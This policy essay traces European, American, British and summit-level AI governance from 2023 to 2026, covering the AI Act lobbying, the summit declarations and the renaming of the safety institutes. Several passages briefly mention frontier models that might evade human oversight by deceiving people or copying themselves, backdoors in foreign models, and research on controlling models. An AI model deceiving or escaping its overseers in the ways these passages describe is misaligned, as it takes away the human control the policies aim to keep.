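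In between, France had gained an AI company of its own, Mistral AI, which three French researchers and others founded in April 2023. It raised €105 million that June, and a 2024 funding round valued it at almost €6 billion, according to Fortune (2025). One of the co-founders was Cédric O, a political ally of Macron. He was junior minister for digital affairs from 26 July 2020 to 20 May 2022, according to HATVP (2023), the French authority that reviews former ministers' jobs for conflicts of interest. France circulated its proposal to cover general-purpose systems a week before he left office.

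By 2023 O was arguing for lighter rules. According to VentureBeat, he said in October that the Act "could kill Mistral" or allow it to grow, depending on its final form. Mistral had opened a lobbying office that summer, according to *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), a statement by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) described O as leading Mistral's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected that former officeholders should stay out of politics in their old field.

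O now had a large stake in the outcome and good access to the president, though his career doesn't prove that he changed his opinion for money. He may not have personally agreed with the compromise text that his government circulated, and running a start-up could have taught him what compliance costs. Kraus finds France's reversal easier to understand in light of Mistral, and adds that Macron had spent years trying to support French start-ups.

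In a November 2023 statement about the rules, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He compared a language model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating the language. The comparison works for a model whose dangers depend entirely on what a customer builds with it, but less well for one that can itself plan and carry out a cyberattack, because C needs a programmer to supply the skill.

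### The reasons the three governments gave

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page paper for the negotiators, France, Germany and Italy wrote that the "inherent risks" lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. They also wrote that Europe needed rules under which "European players can emerge" in the global AI race.

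They opposed what they called "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities, its limits and the results of bias and security tests. A public body could check how developers used the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could consider sanctions after a period of observation and an impact assessment.

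Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) said the agreement was expected to speed up negotiations, but according to Meyer it threw them into disarray. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied that even a minimal code would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms, the same things Parliament wanted the law to require. If Voss was right, the governments objected more to enforcement than to the duties themselves.

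Earlier that month, all three governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. In their paper to the negotiators, they attributed the risk to applications of the models instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also noted that France signed international declarations about grave threats while playing those threats down. Signing a declaration required nothing of France, while the Act could have been expensive for Mistral. The new evidence from those eighteen months, mainly ChatGPT and GPT-4, also gave little reason to think models were less dangerous than before. A revised view of the danger is therefore a poor explanation for France's reversal.

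Concern for national companies better explains the governments' position. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, France and Germany argued in the negotiations that homegrown firms such as Mistral would suffer. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a developer backed by SAP and Bosch. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so its signature needs another explanation, perhaps the wider lobbying by European industry that Meyer mentions.

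Even so, protecting Mistral did not require everything the governments asked for. France's own 2022 text had exempted small and medium-sized firms, and a company as young as Mistral would probably have qualified. France could have tried to restore that exemption, or accepted the "two-tier approach" then under discussion, which would have placed stricter duties on the most powerful models, nearly all of them American. The three governments rejected that approach without giving a reason. They may have expected Mistral to outgrow any exemption, or they may really have believed that no model should face special rules. Either way, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also stood to gain.

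Mistral's interests were closer to those of American firms than talk of European champions implied. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The two companies announced the deal in February 2024, after negotiations on the Act had finished.

The governments lost the main argument, since the final Act has binding duties, fines and two tiers. They did win broad exemptions for open-source models, such as those Mistral released, but not for models with systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies had "captured" the process. That seems too strong, because the law put enforceable duties on all the leading developers over the objections of the EU's three largest economies. Mensch himself has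 since described the regulation as "in a workable state", according to MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose developers in broad terms, so the EU asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice showing how to meet them. A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

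Large technology firms pressed the Commission to weaken the code during its drafting, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory report covered in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The US Mission to the EU also sent a letter objecting to the code. In Europe, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout. Dozens of start-ups asked the EU to stop enforcement, BeBeez reported in the summer of 2025, and days later a group of larger firms and founders, including Mistral's, appealed for a delay. The European critics cited cost and competitiveness. The Commission refused to delay and published the code on 10 July 2025.

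The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It requires them to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.

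Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. A company that dismissed catastrophic risk would be unlikely to choose that chapter, so the partial signature is some evidence that xAI objected to the burden of the rules. It doesn't prove that xAI was unusually concerned about safety, because the Act already imposed the underlying safety duties.

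Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that built on them. His objections were legal and commercial, and he did not argue that the dangers were unreal, though Meta has said more about that elsewhere.

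Signing was probably the easiest way to comply with the Act, whatever a company thought of the rules, so the signatures are not evidence of support for regulation. OpenAI signed two months after Altman had criticised European rules in the Senate. By then the Act was law, and its duties for general-purpose models were about to apply, on 2 August 2025. According to its guidance for customers, OpenAI now publishes training-data summaries "in accordance with our obligations" under the Act, which it must do whether or not its view of regulation has changed.

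### The Liability Directive and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states.

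France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election, as Kraus points out, so at least part of the opposition was European and predated the new American administration. Pressure from that administration may also have influenced Brussels, as Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris that week. Supporters argued that victims needed a remedy, while opponents argued that companies faced too much cost and legal uncertainty on top of the AI Act. Catastrophic risk played little part in the dispute.

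On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a larger retreat in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. For AI, it mainly proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. It did not propose postponing the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready, and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. It did not claim that the high-risk uses had turned out to be safe.

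Negotiators disagreed about how far to go, and both sides argued about the cost and coherence of compliance. The IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reported that Friedrich Merz, German chancellor since May 2025, backed looser rules for industrial AI, arguing that other laws already covered many products. Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, answered that moving everything into sectoral laws would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics".

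The AI part of the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Those bans addressed dangers that had already hurt people.

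In a 2023 paper, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to a voluntary code. By the summer of 2026, the model rules were in force and the EU had postponed many of the rules on uses. Germany had a new government under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who was not bound by the 2023 paper. But companies had complained about the cost of the model rules and then about the cost of the rules on uses, which suggests that the objection was not only to regulating the technology itself.

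## The AI summits from Bletchley to Paris

While the EU was writing its law, governments also met at a series of AI summits. The summit declarations are not binding, but diplomats argue over the wording, so each declaration shows what the governments that signed it were willing to say together at the time.

| Summit | Title | Wording on the gravest dangers | Signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
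| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Shared research on frontier risks, a scientific report, government testing of new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "severe risks" | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU, without China | Thresholds for severe risk, cooperation on safety testing |
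| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | None; mentions "risks of AI to information integrity" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first, without the US and Britain | A platform for public-interest AI, observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | None; mentions "potential security aspects" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, Britain and China | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, research and training |

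### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's British government hosted about 150 people at Bletchley Park. Four of its five objectives for the meeting concerned safety: a shared understanding of frontier risks, international cooperation on them, measures for individual organisations, and joint research on testing. The fifth was to show how developing AI safely would help it be used for good.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments warned of misuse of frontier models and failures to control them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Yet they opened the declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance. The later summits gave more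 space to this theme of opportunity.

The talks at Bletchley went further than the declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants wanted voluntary commitments to become legal duties eventually. The summary also records a suggestion that, in some circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and require it to pass certain "gates" before release. This was a form of prior approval, which Altman called disastrous eighteen months later. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next two summits, in South Korea and France.

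They also made two nearer-term promises. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would lead a scientific report on frontier AI, and governments would test the next generation of models before release, with the companies' cooperation. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the testing access they had agreed to.

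### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, which no longer had "safety" in its title. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU made safety one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. They called the risks "severe" rather than "catastrophic", but described them more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. They said a model might help people make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers took adequate precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the French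 summit. China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Nothing in the ministers' text from Seoul shows that they had become less worried about the danger since Bletchley, although a word count would suggest a retreat. They had put the danger on a wider agenda, as many participants at Bletchley had asked. Those participants wanted governments to treat bias, disinformation and unequal access to AI as urgently as frontier risks.

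### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit (AGORA, 2024).

A company would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how its safeguards would keep risks below them. It would also decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

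This resembles pre-release approval, with the company acting as its own regulator. Each company set its own thresholds, consulting its home government "as appropriate", and could withhold details from the public if they were commercially sensitive enough. The text contains no penalty for breaking a promise.

A little over half of the companies published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, apparently dates from early 2025. It includes frameworks from eleven signatories:

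- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind and Magic
- Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was a draft

IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. Seven companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral's failure to publish is awkward for France, which had argued for looser EU rules partly to help firms like Mistral and then hosted the summit that was the deadline for publishing.

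The frameworks also varied in quality. METR (2025) checked nine newer policies for components including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights from theft, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) METR does not endorse the policies it lists, and it links to an article from the Federation of American Scientists that criticizes existing frameworks for vague thresholds and safeguards that are not cautious enough.

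The governments did worse than the companies at keeping their side of the agreement. The Paris statement does not include the governments' thresholds for severe risk and only notes the companies' voluntary commitments. By early 2025, only company documents contained an official definition of an intolerable AI risk.

### What France had planned

In the Bletchley chair's summary, the British government called the forthcoming French meeting an AI Safety Summit. By May 2024, the leaders at Seoul were calling it the AI Action Summit, so the title changed at least five months before Trump won the November 2024 election.

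France had also begun work on a broader agenda. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the summit's governance working group, reported that the group had met for seven months, which puts its start in about mid-2024. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its subjects included technical standards, ethics guidelines and safety frameworks, so France had kept safety in the preparations as one subject among many.

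Officials may have softened the Paris statement after the US election in the hope of winning Trump's signature. Vance's speech on 11 February came too late to influence it, because all EU member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The full statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists priorities such as wider access to AI, better jobs, sustainable energy use and less concentrated markets. In a short passage on safety, the signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. They did not mention weapons or loss of control, nor did they argue that those dangers had receded.

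France had an economic reason to prefer this agenda. The organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025). Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Kraus described the investments announced around the summit as running to twelve figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. Investors would welcome that message more than a warning about catastrophe, so a host government seeking investment had reason to welcome it too.

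### Vance's speech

Vance organised his speech around four priorities, which Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists in order.

1. **American leadership.** Vance wanted American AI to be the world's "gold standard". The United States, he said, had every component it needed, from chip design to applications, and he intended to keep its lead.
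2. **Less regulation.** He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Nover (2025) notes that he criticised the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. He wanted international rules that would foster AI and not strangle it.
3. **No ideological bias.** He attacked content moderation as "authoritarian censorship", in the words that Deseret News (2025) quotes. He also accused hostile foreign powers of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech.
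4. **Growth for workers.** He promised that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. Industry leaders who feared that it would, he said, missed the point.

He was also suspicious of companies that had asked for regulation. He said those "most aggressively demanding" it were very often "people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He argued that when a huge company requests safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. From the New World, a blog sympathetic to the speech, took the passage as support for its claim that leading AI companies had colluded in spreading a "Doomsayer" narrative.

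Vance was raising the familiar worry about regulatory capture, and whether it applies depends on the rule. He did not discuss details such as the exemption for small developers in Altman's 2023 proposal, or say how to tell a self-serving request from an honest one. He treated requests for safety rules as suspect, which also gave any firm that still wanted licensing a new reason to keep quiet.

Vance, the summit's harshest critic of safety talk, refused to sign its statement, but he did concede that governments should not drop every safety concern. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called that concession in some respects stronger than the leaked summit statement, because Vance at least acknowledged that there was something to worry about.

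### Two refusals in Paris

China, India and all the EU's member states backed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain did not. The first list of supporters had 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries.

Washington's reasons for not signing the Paris statement have to be inferred mainly from Vance's speech, in which he objected to regulation, foreign restrictions on American companies and the emphasis on safety. Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. Its government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security.

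Britain may also have refused because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new American administration, and its stated reason does not rule that out. But that reason is consistent with a government that still took the gravest risks seriously, so it would be a mistake to count the British and American refusals as evidence of the same change.

### New Delhi

A year later, the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit. Fortune (2026), which described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", reported 88 endorsements when the declaration appeared. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes China, Russia and Iran.

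The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In the section "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories wrote that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". They described nearly every new initiative as voluntary, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The wording on security was already in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so it did not come from last-minute bargaining at the summit.

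The New Delhi declaration's silence on catastrophic risk may reflect which countries took part more than any new opinion about the risk. Almost every country there endorsed the declaration, which named no dangerous capabilities, whereas China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement, which described them in detail. India also had other priorities, mainly cheaper access to AI, skills and public services, which matter greatly to countries without a frontier developer. But broad agreement did not always require leaving out catastrophic risk, since the United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which used the word "catastrophic".

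### The G7

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies, allows a comparison because its membership stayed almost the same while the people in office and the circumstances changed.

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies were to test models for biological threats and for the ability to replicate themselves, and to invest in cybersecurity. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the code was based heavily on the commitments that companies had made to the White House. In 2024 the G7 still discussed dangers alongside benefits. Pope Francis addressed its summit in Italy and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

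At their 2025 summit in Canada, G7 leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety". Kraus found that it mainly expresses concern about electricity grids and about "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which is close to Pichai's worry about missing out. The statement does not mention biological threats, which the leaders had asked companies to test for in 2023.

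Changes in leadership explain more here than in Paris. Five of the seven countries had new leaders by June 2025, and the other six governments needed Trump's agreement for a joint text. His administration distrusted international AI rules and was threatening allies with tariffs, so the other governments had good reason to avoid a dispute over wording. However, Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni were in office for both documents. They either changed their minds or accepted a text in 2025 that left out some of what they believed.

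The starting point also affects how large the shift appears. The G7's statements on AI between 2016 and 2018 were mostly optimistic, with some attention to accountability and misuse. Kraus describes the later path as a "full circle" in which alarm rose after ChatGPT and then gave way to the older enthusiasm, which would make 2023 the unusual year. But the models of 2025 were far more capable than those of 2017, so the earlier tone needs more justification in 2025 than it did originally.

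### Did the assessed danger fall?

The report commissioned at Bletchley allows a more direct test of whether beliefs about the risk changed. Bengio's group published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. If governments had stopped warning of catastrophe because the science had become more reassuring, that change should appear in these reports.

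The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that evidence was gradually emerging of risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also said that experts disagreed deeply, with some thinking such risks were decades away and others expecting harm to society at large within a few years. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Experts still disagreed about loss of control. The assessed danger remained uncertain, and it had grown for some kinds of misuse.

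A politician could have read the disagreement and sided with the sceptics. A government could also have kept the same view of the danger but come to expect much larger benefits, and AI companies' growing revenues gave it some grounds for doing so. That would be a real change of belief about what a country stood to lose by moving slowly, but not about catastrophe. It would be easier to believe if the governments had made that argument in these declarations, but they did not. The ministers at Seoul had looked forward to the full report's publication before the French summit. It was published on time, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it.

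## The American and British governments

The United States and Britain both signed the Bletchley Declaration but refused to sign the Paris statement. Both had changed governments in between. Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Trump had promised for over a year to undo Biden's AI policy, so his election largely explains what followed in Washington. Britain is the more revealing case because the same party, Labour, promised stricter AI rules than Sunak wanted and then put them off.

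### Biden's commitments and executive order

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Three months later Biden issued an executive order that made some reporting compulsory. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it.

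In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. The order covered what he called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were models that might automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

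Developers of such models had to tell the government about planned training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

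The reporting duty didn't give the government power to block a release, so it was much weaker than the licences that Altman had proposed. But Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people make weapons. The Trump administration later claimed that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This claim was a fair guess about where the order could lead, though it exaggerated what companies already had to do.

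Much of the order had little to do with catastrophic risk. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. In the order, Biden wrote about fraud, privacy and workers' rights, and wanted AI policy to advance "equity and civil rights". Someone could therefore oppose the order without objecting to its tests for biological weapons.

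### Trump's promise to repeal it

Trump attacked the order within about two months. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel it on "Day One" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans repeated the promise, called the order "dangerous" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. According to Fortune (2024), AI was not yet a top concern for voters, so the promise probably decided few votes.

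Trump and his party complained about censorship, ideology and lost innovation. They did not argue in those statements that AI could not help terrorists build weapons. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later.

In *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but named no danger from the technology itself. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump did not identify which existing policies were holding AI back. His officials were therefore able to keep several parts of Biden's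 programme that they found useful.

Trump's position on the order had not changed since 2023, so the repeal is better explained by his election than by changed beliefs or strategic repositioning. Biden had wanted the reports, and Trump did not.

Some of Trump's advisers disputed the danger, though the administration's own plans were less dismissive of it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, on a "doomer industrial complex". The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

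### A new name for the American institute

The Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

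The U.S. Department of Commerce said that CAISI would now make voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden features that an attacker could exploit. The department's examples did not include loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" probably made it harder to justify work on dangers that nobody had yet observed.

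CAISI also had to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This was awkward because CAISI also tested models for danger, and a finding that an American model was hazardous would be an argument for the foreign rules it was trying to prevent.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risk to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". MacKenzie was right about the testing, but Carvao's reading fits the new diplomatic role better. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI as evaluating the most advanced American and foreign models.

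### Dangers in the AI Action Plan

The administration's plan, published in July 2025 and reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), opens with deregulation: "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But the administration also wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and it wanted CAISI to test for these risks in partnership with developers.

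The plan also acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", so engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpreting and controlling models. Researchers who worry about loss of control want much the same work, but the plan's stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence.

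On biosecurity, the plan was in one respect stricter than Biden's order. Both dealt with companies that make synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might order to build a pathogen. Biden wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, but he let suppliers attest to their own compliance. Trump's officials wanted customer checks and enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They were willing to impose duties on biology laboratories and their suppliers, but relied mostly on cooperation from AI developers.

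| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump administration, June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Reasons for reporting duties | Named as risks in the plan and in CAISI's duties |
| Evading human control | Named as a danger | Not among the plan's listed national security risks, but the plan supports research on control |
| Bias and misinformation | Harms for agencies to reduce | NIST to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its risk framework |
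| Test results from developers | Compulsory reports above a threshold | Voluntary agreements |

Some people who work on AI risk welcomed the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the plan's section on testing for national security risks first. The law firm Steptoe thought the plan showed concern about "a range of AI safety issues, even if it does not use that phrase", but noted that most of the measures were guidance, standards and voluntary tests.

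According to Kraus, the administration might avoid the phrase "AI safety" because some Republicans regard it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" tied to censorship over race and gender. If Kraus is right, the administration's change of vocabulary makes its disagreement with Biden about weapons and cyberattacks look larger than it is. The two administrations still disagreed about whether companies should have to report, but that gap had narrowed by May 2026, when, according to Platformer, officials were discussing government reviews of new models before release.

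### Sunak's warning

Britain's Conservative government took the danger seriously but did not want a law. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement in which hundreds of experts compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He said AI might make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme cases, humanity might lose control of it completely. He also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen.

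But he said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". His reasons were that Britain should presume in favour of innovation as "a point of principle", and that legislators could not write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". The government would first learn what models could do. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this purpose, and now announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute.

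Sunak argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework", yet his institute would depend on those companies for access to their models. Politico later reported that most of them had been slow to provide it. The Institute for Government contrasted Sunak's activity abroad on future risks with his light-touch approach to regulation at home. Sunak saw no conflict between safety and growth, and said that leading in "safe AI" would attract jobs and investment.

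In his speech, Sunak spoke more openly about extinction than most leaders have, but he also opposed early legislation. A government's position on regulation therefore does not reliably show how dangerous it thinks AI is.

### Labour's promise and the missing bill

In opposition, Labour attacked the gap between Sunak's warnings and his policy. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, said Britain was being "left behind by the US and EU". He wanted to require companies to report plans to train models beyond a certain capability, to test those models under independent oversight and to keep them secure. In February 2024 he promised a statutory code that would require companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

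The party's manifesto followed in June. LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported its promise of binding rules for safe development, and Computer Weekly quoted its pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* explained that Labour meant to put the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. The plan was modest, since it would have held those companies to what they had already promised and would not have covered smaller developers.

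Labour won the election on 4 July 2024, and Kyle became technology secretary. Two weeks later the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models. But Leonard reported in *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* that the speech did not announce a bill. The omission alone means little, since a new government needs time to draft a technical law.

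In January 2025 the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan to expand computing power and spread AI through the economy and public services. Kraus pointed out that ministers found time for this plan while continuing to delay the bill. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, more than two years after the manifesto. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

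In practice, Labour had kept Sunak's arrangement, in which a government institute tests models and the companies decide how far to cooperate. Kyle had called for a law because he thought that arrangement was too weak.

### From safety to security in London

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. According to Kraus, the institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", whereas Sunak had explicitly included bias and misinformation in its work.

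This change matters less for catastrophic risk than the name suggests. The institute dropped some of the subjects least related to mass casualties and kept the most closely related ones, so people worried mainly about discrimination lost more than people worried mainly about weapons.

Britain and the United States stopped treating two subjects as safety work within a few months of each other, and Trump's allies disliked both subjects. Britain may have made the change to stay on good terms with the United States. The change is also consistent with Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris statement, which was partly that it didn't cover national security enough.

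### Did the tests show less danger?

Lutnick cited no test results showing that frontier models had turned out to be safer, though officials should have had such results if that was why they renamed the institutes. He accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship. Seven weeks later, the Action Plan predicted new national security risks from the most powerful models.

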